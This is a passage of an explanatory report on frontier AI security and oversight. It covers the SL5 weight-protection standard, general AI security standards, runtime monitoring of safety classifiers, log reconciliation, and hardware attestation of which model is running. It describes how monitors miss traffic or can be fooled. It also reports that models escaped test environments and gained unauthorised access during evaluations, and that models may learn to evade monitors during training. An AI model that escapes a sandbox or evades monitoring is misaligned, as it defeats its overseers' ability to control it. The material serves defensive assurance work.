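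The task force has in mind an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The main intended user is an AI company close to fully automating its own research. The task force wants such companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so.

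Version 0.1 contains 43 controls in 10 families. Almost half are in two families, communications protection (11) and supply chain risk (9). Version 0.1 focuses on controls that take years to prepare, because a company can tighten its password rules in a week but can't quickly redesign a chip or rebuild a data centre. It leaves most ordinary high-security controls to later versions, so a company that met all 43 would not meet a complete SL5 standard.

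The design centres on Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of a network where the most sensitive models run. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside them. Each enclave must be in a single building, and the SL5 network around it must not connect to any outside network.

Many of the controls are easy to check. Secure areas must not have windows unless safety codes require them, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Connections between buildings must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. Other controls are much looser. For most of the supply chain controls, the added guidance is mainly an instruction to apply another NIST publication.

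Control AC-4(15) shows especially clearly how a company could take every measure a control requires and still let through the attacks that SL5 is supposed to stop. It requires companies to screen incoming data for attacks on AI models, such as poisoned training data. The standard describes the best available defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so it also requires companies to isolate incoming data and invest in better detection.

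The standard also doesn't suit a service open to customers, because an SL5 network has no publicly accessible components and its models are for internal use. If a company ran a model inside an enclave and also served it online from an ordinary data centre, an attacker could steal the copy in the data centre. RAND likewise concluded in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need more research and development.

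Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because only governments can provide counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration. Thiergart and colleagues also question whether any long-distance network link can be secure against a state. If none can, companies may have to carry large transfers between sites on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres. It is also unclear whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

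Another open question is who decides that a facility conforms. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building. The authors ask whether this first-party declaration would provide meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### One control, from text to evidence

The SL5 version of SC-7(10) shows what an assessor would need. Under its guidance, companies should physically limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, enough that stealing the weights would take an unacceptably long time even if nobody noticed the attempt. This works because the weights are much larger than the text a model writes.

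The standard does not specify a limit, so each company must calculate its own. Suppose a company's model weights take up 2 terabytes, and it wants stealing them to take at least six months. If it caps its outgoing connection at 1 megabit per second, copying the weights would take about 185 days. The same connection could carry about 20,000 words of English text per second, which may be plenty for a research team.

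The assessor would probably ask for the following evidence:

- **The completed requirement.** This includes the cap, the calculation behind it and the frequency of exfiltration tests. The assessor should check the assumptions too. If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, copying them would take only 46 days.
- **A map of every outgoing connection.** The assessor would compare this with the actual cables in the building, because one forgotten maintenance link would make the cap useless.
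- **The settings of the device that enforces the cap.** The guidance calls for enforcement in hardware. If an administrator can raise the limit with a software command, the device fails the requirement even if the current number is right.
- **A live test.** The assessor would try to send out a large dummy file and measure how quickly it arrived.
- **Traffic totals for the whole period.** At 1 megabit per second, at most 10.8 gigabytes can leave in a day. If the records show 15 gigabytes on 12 May, the cap was not working that day.
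- **Records of past tests and of disks that left the building.** Since large transfers may travel on encrypted disks, the assessor needs to know who approved each one and where it went.

If all of this is in order, the assessor can conclude that the company met the control during the period. This doesn't show that the weights are safe from theft by a state, which might persuade the people who handle the disks to hand one over.

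The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. How much a cap helps depends largely on how much data the company needs to send. If the imaginary company needed 1 gigabit per second to serve the public, an attacker who took over the connection could copy the same weights in about four and a half hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept that companies need alternative controls if the model is not much larger than its required output.

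### General standards for AI security

Most organisations that use AI don't need to resist a billion-dollar espionage operation, and standards bodies have been writing more general documents for them. These documents differ in how directly an assessor examines the AI system.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard to which Anthropic is certified, was published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for its AI work, so a certificate covers the management process and not a particular model. *MERIDIAN* (Tora, 2026), a catalogue of AI security controls, also treats it as a governance standard. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate similarly covers how an organisation manages information security, not a particular model.

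The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standard EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to retirement. An assessor would therefore have to examine how an organisation develops and maintains a system, as well as the system itself.

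ETSI announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), lists it as valid from 31 December 2025 and does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. When techUK published *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* in January, ETSI was still working on TS 104 216, a companion document on how to assess conformity. Without a shared method, two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

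A newer ETSI specification, TS 104 033, covers the data centre and cloud platforms that host AI and comes closer to a test of running equipment. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control over a machine. An assessor can test this by trying to log in remotely. The platform should also keep secure logs and isolate customers who share AI chips. However, a platform could meet every requirement while hosting a model with no safeguards against misuse.

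NIST is preparing overlays for AI, but progress has been slow. It planned to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which is still the newest document on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST gave the project that name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

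The project has five planned use cases, including chatbots, AI agents and controls for AI developers. The overlay for developers would be most relevant to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST says that organisations may borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so using an overlay would not by itself show that an organisation conforms to all of it.

NIST's separate Cyber AI Profile is broader still. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes the December 2025 draft as a set of security outcomes with suggested priorities from 1 to 3. The profile can help a company decide what to work on but is less suited to a pass-or-fail assessment.

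Other European standards are being prepared to support the EU's AI Act. In October 2025, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, for comment. It covers the provider's processes. They were also working on a cybersecurity standard for AI systems. In August 2026, ETSI proposed 17 standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). These standards apply to digital products in general.

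| Document | What an assessor would examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published 2023; certification available |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Practices and technical measures over an AI system's life | Published; assessment method in development in January 2026 |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | The computing platform that hosts AI | Published 2026 |
| NIST's AI overlays | Controls in an organisation and its AI systems | In preparation; outline issued January 2026 |
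| prEN 18286 | A provider's quality management | Draft out for comment in October 2025 |
| SL5 Standard | Buildings, hardware, staff and networks for the most sensitive models | Preliminary draft, March 2026 |

Some assessment bodies now offer to test AI products directly. In October 2026, the British standards organisation BSI launched schemes covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A performance test assesses the product more directly than management certification does, but a model that performs well can still be easy to steal.

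### The level that leading laboratories have reached

Outsiders have little reliable information about how the leading AI companies score on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, the leader of the SL5 work said that the companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Some of this secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed account of the companies' defences would help attackers.

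The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. This is plausible, but outsiders have no published assessments to check it against. RAND wrote more tentatively in 2026 that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels of its parallel scale for algorithmic insights.

A system could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard without reaching RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. RAND includes insider threats among the attackers that an SL3 system should withstand, whereas ASL-3 no longer covers sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's announcement of ASL-3 protections therefore does not establish whether its own systems reach SL3.

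Known incidents give some reason for doubt. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is different from stealing its weights, so the Anthropic incident does not show that the company was below SL3. But the SL3 benchmark requires a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company, and a breach through a contractor is evidence of weakness there.

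There is better evidence that companies have not reached SL5, the top of the scale. The SL5 Task Force, which developed its standard with people from frontier AI companies, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at those companies do not reach SL5. The necessary hardware is also incomplete. For example, Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial chip makers do not design these protections to withstand physical attacks.

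## Turning a written requirement into a check on a running system

Frameworks and standards are written mostly in ordinary language, which a computer can't check against a million requests a day. Somebody first has to rewrite each requirement as a condition on events, meaning things that happen in the system at a definite time and leave a record.

### From a sentence to a condition

Take the sentence "dangerous requests are screened by a classifier". One reasonable rewriting is that, for every request served within the boundary, a classifier of an approved version ran before the system released the answer. In logical notation:

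□ ∀r. (released(r) ∧ inside(r) → ◆ ∃v. (ran(r, v) ∧ approved(v)))

The box means "at all times" and the diamond means "at some earlier time". The formula means that whenever the system releases an answer to a request r inside the boundary, a classifier of some approved version v must already have run on r. If the system records each of these events with a request number and a time, a short program can test the condition.

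The rewritten requirement settles several questions that the original left open. It drops the word "dangerous" because the company doesn't know which requests are dangerous until it has screened them. If the condition covered only dangerous requests, the company would need a second, better classifier to check the first.

The condition requires only that the classifier ran, which is weaker than most readers would expect "screened" to mean. It would still hold if the classifier flagged an answer and the system sent it anyway. To rule this out, the company has to add a condition that the classifier's score was below the blocking threshold. It also has to decide what happens when the classifier doesn't respond in time. Letting those requests through avoids annoying customers, but it means the service sends some answers without a score.

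"Before" is ambiguous when a model sends its answer word by word. If the classifier must finish before the first word goes out, it can examine only the question. If it must finish only before the last word, the user may already have read most of a dangerous answer. With a classifier that updates its score as the model writes, the system should release each piece of the answer only after the classifier has scored everything up to and including that piece.

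Checking whether a classifier version is "approved" requires a dated list of approved versions and a rule about who can add to it. Otherwise an engineer in a hurry could approve a version that blocks nothing. The boundary needs a similar list of exemptions. In May 2025, Anthropic exempted some manually vetted users from its classifiers' restrictions. A check that ignored this exemption would flag every request from those users as a violation.

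*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) rewrites requirements from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, in formal logic. In one example, a hospital may send a patient's information only if the patient has previously consented, or if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment. A program can check most of this rule against records of messages, roles and consents. But it relies on the sender to label each message with the patient and the type of information it contains, so a mislabelled message could pass.

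### Runtime verification

A monitor is a program that watches events and reports when they violate a condition, and runtime verification is the study of such programs. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts this approach with model checking, which examines every possible behaviour of a system in advance. Model checking needs an accurate description of the system, which nobody has for a large AI model and the service around it. A monitor doesn't need one, but it can check only what the system actually did.

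At any moment, a monitor gives one of three verdicts: the condition has been permanently met, it has been permanently violated, or it is too early to say. After the imaginary company's nine-hour failure on 12 May, for example, its claim about the quarter stays false even if the classifier works perfectly until 30 June. One unscreened request would make the quarterly claim just as false as 400,000 would, so the company will also want a separate verdict for each request.

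The tools for this are fairly mature. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues) describes more than a decade of work on MonPoly, a monitor that can check events as they occur or check logs afterwards. A large service produces more records than one machine can easily check. *Checking System Compliance by Slicing and Monitoring Logs* (Harvan, Basin and colleagues, 2013), a collaboration that included Google, addresses this by dividing the logs into slices.

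### What observation can refute or confirm

Some requirements are easy to catch a company breaking and impossible to prove it has kept. Others are the reverse. It depends on how the requirement refers to the future:

| Requirement | Can observation refute it? | Can observation confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The system screens every answer before release | Yes, with one unscreened answer | Not while the service continues |
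| The company will hold a red-teaming exercise | No, it could still hold one later | Yes, once it has held one |
| The company will fix every jailbreak that users report | No, it could still fix the open ones | Not while users can report more |
| The company will fix every reported jailbreak within 72 hours | Yes, when 72 hours have passed without a fix | Not while users can report more |
| The system screened every answer from 1 April to 30 June | Yes, with one unscreened answer | Yes, after 30 June, if the records are complete |

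The first requirement is a safety property, meaning that any violation becomes visible after a finite number of observations. ("Safety" is a technical term here, and a rule about invoices can also be a safety property.) The second and third are liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) gives the example of every request eventually receiving an answer. No monitor can confirm or refute this, because a request that has waited for a year might get its answer tomorrow, and a perfect record so far doesn't guarantee an answer to the next request.

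Researchers haven't agreed on which properties count as monitorable. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) treats monitorability as a spectrum, depending on whether a monitor has to identify all violations, all successes or both. In practice, a safety framework can make its requirements easier to check by including deadlines. If Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks, a clock and a list of reports would have been enough to find a breach.

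A deadline for a later action also affects where the check can run. According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), some rule systems for AI agents can require that something happened earlier but not that something must follow. Each check only permits or denies the next action. OpenAI's rule is that staff should pause an activity unless they can clear an alert within 30 minutes. People break this rule by doing nothing, so checking it requires a separate timer to detect when the 30 minutes have run out.

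Requirements that use words such as "adequate" or "strong enough" are harder to check, because no event in the system corresponds to those words. For instance, a classifier that understands only English can produce a log that looks as complete as a good classifier's. Strength also depends on how the system would handle attacks that nobody has tried yet, and the logs contain no records of those.

Garg and colleagues met the same problem in HIPAA. For example, the law lets a hospital give information to the police if the hospital believes a death was suspicious. A program can't determine what a hospital believes, so they marked such terms as subjective and left them to people. They estimated that a computer could settle every part of only 17 of the law's 84 clauses on sending information, and at least 80% of the parts in another 24. Their program checks what it can and returns a shorter policy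 containing only the parts it couldn't settle.

An AI company could treat its safety framework the same way. The monitor would check that the classifier ran, that the red-teaming happened on time and that the right executive signed the report. People would decide whether the safeguards were adequate. The company could also replace "adequate" with a measurable threshold, such as catching 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests every week. A monitor can check the weekly result, but somebody still has to justify the 95% and the choice of requests.

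### Ten million requests

Suppose the imaginary company's gateway, which receives customers' requests, counts 10,000,000 requests over ten days in June. The classifier's log for the same period has 9,640,000 entries, each with a score. The team that runs the classifier divides the number of scores by the number of entries and reports 100% coverage.

The arithmetic is right, but the gateway's independent count shows that 360,000 requests, or 3.6%, are missing from the classifier's log.

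Not all of these are violations. The company looks up the missing requests by number and sorts them:

| Requests missing from the classifier's log | Number | Did they violate the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed requests that the gateway rejected | 25,000 | No, because nobody received an answer |
| Requests from laboratories with approved exemptions | 70,000 | No, if the boundary excludes them |
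| Requests from one cloud reseller, which still used an old route that bypassed the classifier | 250,000 | Yes |
| Requests that nobody can explain | 15,000 | Presumably, until somebody explains them |

Without the first two groups, the system served 9,905,000 requests within the boundary and screened 9,640,000 of them, so coverage was 97.3%. But coverage for the reseller's customers on the old route was zero, and an attacker who found that route could use it for every request. A company should therefore report coverage for each route as well as the average.

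The company also needs to match individual requests to log entries, because comparing totals can miss errors. If a server sent 40,000 requests to the classifier twice, the log would cover only 9,600,000 different requests, and the true gap would be 400,000. The company also needs to check the times, since a score produced after the answer went out doesn't satisfy the condition.

A missing record doesn't prove that a request went unscreened, so "no record" and "not screened" should be separate categories. If a classifier's record arrives ten minutes late, a monitor that doesn't allow for delays will wrongly report an unscreened request. If the record never arrives, the classifier may still have run. A company that can't tell the two cases apart has failed to demonstrate conformance, though it may still have conformed. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*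 (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) presents a monitoring method for systems in which messages to the monitor arrive late or not at all.

### Events that never reach the log

The gateway's count is independent of the classifier, but it includes only requests that pass through the gateway. If a staff tool connects directly to the servers that run the model, its requests appear in neither log, so comparing the logs won't reveal them. A count from the model servers would include them. If those servers produced 10,300,000 answers in the same ten days and the gateway delivered 9,975,000, the other 325,000 bypassed the gateway.

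Bollig describes a system that produces exactly the same observations whether or not an error has occurred, so no monitor that relies on those observations can detect the error. This is the main weakness of monitoring, and better software can't remove it. Real systems can come close to this case. A single flag switched off both blocking and logging for some of Anthropic's traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No single setting should therefore be able to disable both a control and the evidence that it is working.

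Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence on how much the records matter in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They ran MonPoly and a similar monitor of their own over recorded runs of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Their five general rules required an approval or similar step before risky actions such as deleting files or sending money. On one public collection of runs, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

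The false alarm rate was high mainly because the recorded runs contained no approvals. Without them, each rule flagged every risky action, and a simple list of forbidden words would have given the same results as the formal logic. In banking tasks, where harmless runs also involve moving money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The harmless sample was small, at 123 runs, but the explanation doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

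Records can also be false. Kekatos and colleagues tested a more specific rule that checked where a payment recipient's details came from. An attacker who planted one line of text could defeat a naive version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by accepting only details that came from the lookup meant to supply them. For the imaginary company, the equivalent would be to have the gateway assign request numbers and exemptions, and to ignore any that customers attach.

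Under its "eyes on everything" goal, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to analyse them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company is close to meeting this and related goals. Even if it met this goal, the company would still decide which activities count as "critical" and need to be logged.

### Checks for daily use

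Most companies will not write their whole safety framework in temporal logic, and they don't need to. A few simpler checks would find many failures, though each would miss some.

The first step is to list every way to get an answer from the model, including the app, the programming interface and resellers, as well as staff tools, contractors' platforms, test environments and training runs. Comparing this list with network settings and active access keys can reveal forgotten routes.

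Test environments are easy to leave out of an inventory. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out of a test in 2026. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest rather than on every run in which a model used tools. An inventory would show such a gap only if it also listed which controls apply to each route. It would still miss a route that someone opened yesterday or one that runs entirely on a partner's equipment.

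Comparing the two logs, as in the example of the ten million requests, finds requests that took a known route but skipped a control. A company can automate the comparison and run it every hour. The comparison misses requests that appear in neither log, and it doesn't show whether the classifier's decisions were right.

Test requests can find failures that don't appear in the logs. The company sets the classifier to always block a certain harmless phrase, then sends that phrase down every route, including through an ordinary account with each reseller. If an answer comes back, the route is unprotected. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless test file in the same way. An hourly test would have detected the nine-hour failure on 12 May within about an hour, but a daily test could have missed it.

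A test request doesn't check routes missing from the inventory, and a classifier that blocks one agreed phrase may still miss real weapons questions. The company's test account may also have different settings from a customer's. For evaluations that run models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends a more demanding test, in which evaluators first ask the model itself to look for ways out of the isolated test environment, under close human supervision and without internet access.

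Alerts on configuration changes can catch a problem before it affects any traffic. The company lists the settings that matter, such as the blocking threshold, the routing rules and any flag that turns a classifier off, and sends an alert to a second person when one changes. These alerts miss failures in which no setting changes, such as when a classifier becomes overloaded and stops responding. They also work only if people take them seriously. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

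Expiry dates help remove exceptions that have outlived their purpose. For example, if a vaccine laboratory's exemption ends on 30 June unless somebody renews it, it will lapse if everyone forgets about it. This works best if the gateway enforces the date, because a calendar reminder is easy to ignore. An expiry date doesn't help if nobody registered the exception, or if a manager renews every exemption without reading it. Some exceptions are also accidental. In August 2026, Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from unintentionally running agents with weaker safeguards than its new ones.

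Continuous control monitoring combines such checks into a programme. NIST's Special Publication 800-137, from 2011, describes how US federal agencies can set one up. An agency chooses measures for its controls, decides how often to check each one, and reports and acts on the results. "Continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, so a monthly check can qualify. That may be reasonable for a rule about locked doors, but it is too infrequent for a classifier that engineers update every week.

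NIST also maintains the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a set of formats that let software read control catalogues, security plans and assessment results. If the company uses OSCAL to record its test results and how often it must test for data theft under SC-7(10), a program can automatically report an overdue test. The same approach can identify controls that have no owner or no recent evidence. But correctly formatted OSCAL can still contain false statements about controls, and a programme built on it can check only the controls that somebody has written down.

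### Blocking and later review

A check can either stop an answer or action before it happens, or examine the record afterwards.

The most reliable way to screen every answer before release is to build the requirement into the gateway, so that it releases an answer only with a valid score from an approved classifier. If the classifier failed, the service would stop instead of letting unscreened answers through. On 12 May, this would have left customers without answers for nine hours, which is probably the main reason a company might choose a different design. The rule also covers only answers that pass through the gateway.

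*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents. Before each tool call, the system checks whether adding that call to the actions so far would break the written rules. If it would, the system asks the model for a different action, and after a fixed number of attempts it returns an error. The paper includes a proof that every completed run complies with the rules as written, but a run could still violate a requirement that no rule captures.

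Blocking checks must decide quickly and with incomplete information, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. Because their general rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking. Warnings can also come late or not at all. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful action. In 17.7%, a rule fired only at that action, so a blocking system would have had no earlier warning, and in the rest no rule fired.

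When a company reviews transcripts later, it can use slower, more powerful tools and look at whole conversations or compare many users. In 2025, Anthropic used stronger classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers might have missed. A company that keeps its transcripts can also review them again when it learns of a new kind of attack. But later review can't undo an answer the system has already given, and reviewing only a sample may miss a violation.

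Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then added a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

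OpenAI's new monitoring falls between the two approaches. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear a serious alert. Even if everyone follows the procedure, an agent could continue for about an hour after the system finds a concern. This is much faster than a monthly review, but still gives an agent enough time to do serious damage.

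### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring adds computing work equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between tasks. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to produce its output. The monitoring covers training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools, as well as all use of Astra with tools. The estimate therefore does not apply to screening ordinary customer traffic.

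The figure also doesn't show how much computing OpenAI uses for monitoring overall. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors. Monitoring would add about 10% to the total if that share were half, and 1% if it were a twentieth. A company under pressure to cut costs could therefore monitor a smaller share of its computing without weakening any detector.

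Reconciliation costs far less because it doesn't require a model to read anything. For each request, the company needs only a request number, a few timestamps, a classifier version and a score. At 200 bytes per request, the records for 10 million requests would take up 2 gigabytes, which fits easily on a phone, so cost is a poor reason for not knowing a classifier's coverage. The records also raise fewer privacy concerns than full transcripts because they needn't contain the text of conversations.

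Staff time can be a bigger expense. If a monitor flagged one in a thousand of the 10 million requests, and a person spent five minutes on each flagged request, the reviews would take more than 800 hours, or about ten people working full-time for ten working days. A company can reduce the work by raising the alert threshold, but it will then miss more real problems.

If a model earns lower rewards during training whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour, it may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic modified its new classifier for training environments to reduce this incentive. A company that used the blocking version everywhere would have more uniform coverage but might end up with a model that is harder to monitor.

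## Proving which model and software are running

A safety test describes the model and settings the testers used. Suppose outside experts spend March attacking version 4.1 of the imaginary company's model, with version 7 of its classifier switched on, and publish a careful report. In May, a customer sends the service a question. Nothing in the answer shows whether version 4.1 wrote it or whether version 7 checked it.

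The running system can differ from the tested one by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely next token, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The paper also cites a comparison of companies that host the open model Kimi K2. On a rough measure of tool use, some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version.

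A provider can also run a different model on purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a provider covertly using a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. A cheaper model saves the provider money, and few customers would notice if it answered one request in ten.

Outsiders can get evidence from the hardware that runs the model, or by comparing its answers with what the right model would have written.

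### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it has loaded. It usually describes a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's administrators can't read it. An attestation involves four steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different one.
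2. **Signing.** The chip signs the hashes with a key that software can't read. NVIDIA fuses such a key into each of its Blackwell AI chips during manufacture. In the design that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, the chip creates a second key at start-up for signing attestations, and the permanent key vouches for it.
3. **Comparison.** The customer's software checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. It then compares the hashes with published reference values, which are the hashes of the approved software.
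4. **Encryption.** If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts the request so that only the attested machine can read it. Otherwise a provider could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

The customer's software should also send the chip a new random number each time to include in its attestation. Without one, an attacker could reuse an old attestation indefinitely. According to the blog post *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, the security firm Trail of Bits found this flaw in Meta's system for processing WhatsApp users' AI requests. Meta has since fixed it.

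For the imaginary company, the hashes would have to cover the model's weights, the classifier and the program that holds back answers until the classifier has scored them. An attestation that covered only the weights would show that version 4.1 was running, but not whether the classifier was on.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed it to protect users' privacy, but the design also lets outsiders check what software is running. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each server has a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, which holds the keys for decrypting requests. A server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add code while the server is running. Apple also left out remote shells, which administrators normally use to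 log in and make changes.

Apple publishes the hashes of all this code in a transparency log, a public list that it can add entries to but can't remove them from without detection. Before sending a request, a user's device checks the servers' attestations against the log and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is listed. Apple could still write a harmful version of the software, but it would have to list that version publicly before any device would send requests to servers running it.

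Apple also publishes the software itself, because researchers can't tell what it does from a log of hashes. It promises to do this within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A new version could therefore handle requests for almost three months before researchers could inspect it. If they then found a problem, Apple couldn't deny having released that version.

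Apple mostly publishes compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. It also releases some of the source code, but researchers can't confirm that this code produced the programs on the servers. They would need reproducible builds to do that, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that neither Apple nor Meta had fully achieved reproducible builds.

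The system also depends partly on people following procedures. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components, seals the server and checks it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server then gets a certificate, and users' devices won't send anything to a server without one. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined Apple's controls over this provisioning system for May 2025 to April 2026.

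An AI company could use the same design for a safeguard. If the imaginary company put its gateway and classifier into a logged software image, customers' devices could refuse to contact a server that lacked them. An engineer would then have to publish a new log entry before removing the classifier. But the log would not show whether the classifier had crashed.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

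Confidential computing means running software inside trusted execution environments. It began on ordinary processors, but large AI models run on specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how the two kinds of chip now work together. The processor attests to the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that runs the software, and the GPU attests to its own state. The system encrypts data travelling between them, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both attestations pass. This protects the model's weights and users' requests.

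The largest models need many GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems can join up to eight in one protected group, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that protects a rack of 72. NVIDIA claims speeds of up to 98% of normal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites a slowdown of less than 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Lost speed is therefore no longer a strong argument against attestation.

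In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple added two protections because it no longer makes all the hardware, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. It keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak users' data, it also requires attestation based on keys from at least two independent manufacturers, so a single dishonest or compromised supplier can't fake it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users may not have had all of them. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple also made the software that manages these machines open source.

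Other companies can rent similar equipment. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs on Google Cloud. For one of its confidential computing products, Google also lets customers have Intel check the attestations, so they don't have to rely on Google to vouch for its own machines.

Trusted hardware can also connect a safety test to the model that customers use. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the auditor and the company load the test questions, the testing program and the model into a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and signs the result. The result goes into a public registry, and a customer can then check that the model answering requests is the one that earned the score. This procedure lets the company keep its weights hidden from the auditor and the auditor keep the questions hidden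 from the company. The paper describes a working prototype built with Meta's Llama 3.1. The method proves only that a model got a certain score, so the result's usefulness still depends on the quality of the test.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

Someone with a trusted copy of a model can check its answers without special hardware by running the copy on the same requests. But a model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the answers can differ even when the provider is honest. Karvonen and colleagues solve this by having the provider and the checker use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

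For each possible next token *i*, the model produces a score ℓᵢ. The serving software adds random noise *T*·*g*ᵢ, where *T* (the temperature) sets the amount of randomness, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker uses the seed to recreate the same noise, then calculates:

δ = (ℓᵥ + *T*·*g*ᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + *T*·*g*꜀)

Here *v* is the token the checker would have picked and *c* is the one the provider says its model picked. If they are the same, δ is zero. Rounding differences between computers occasionally produce a small positive δ, and a different model produces larger ones more often. The checker averages δ over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is higher than rounding differences alone would produce.

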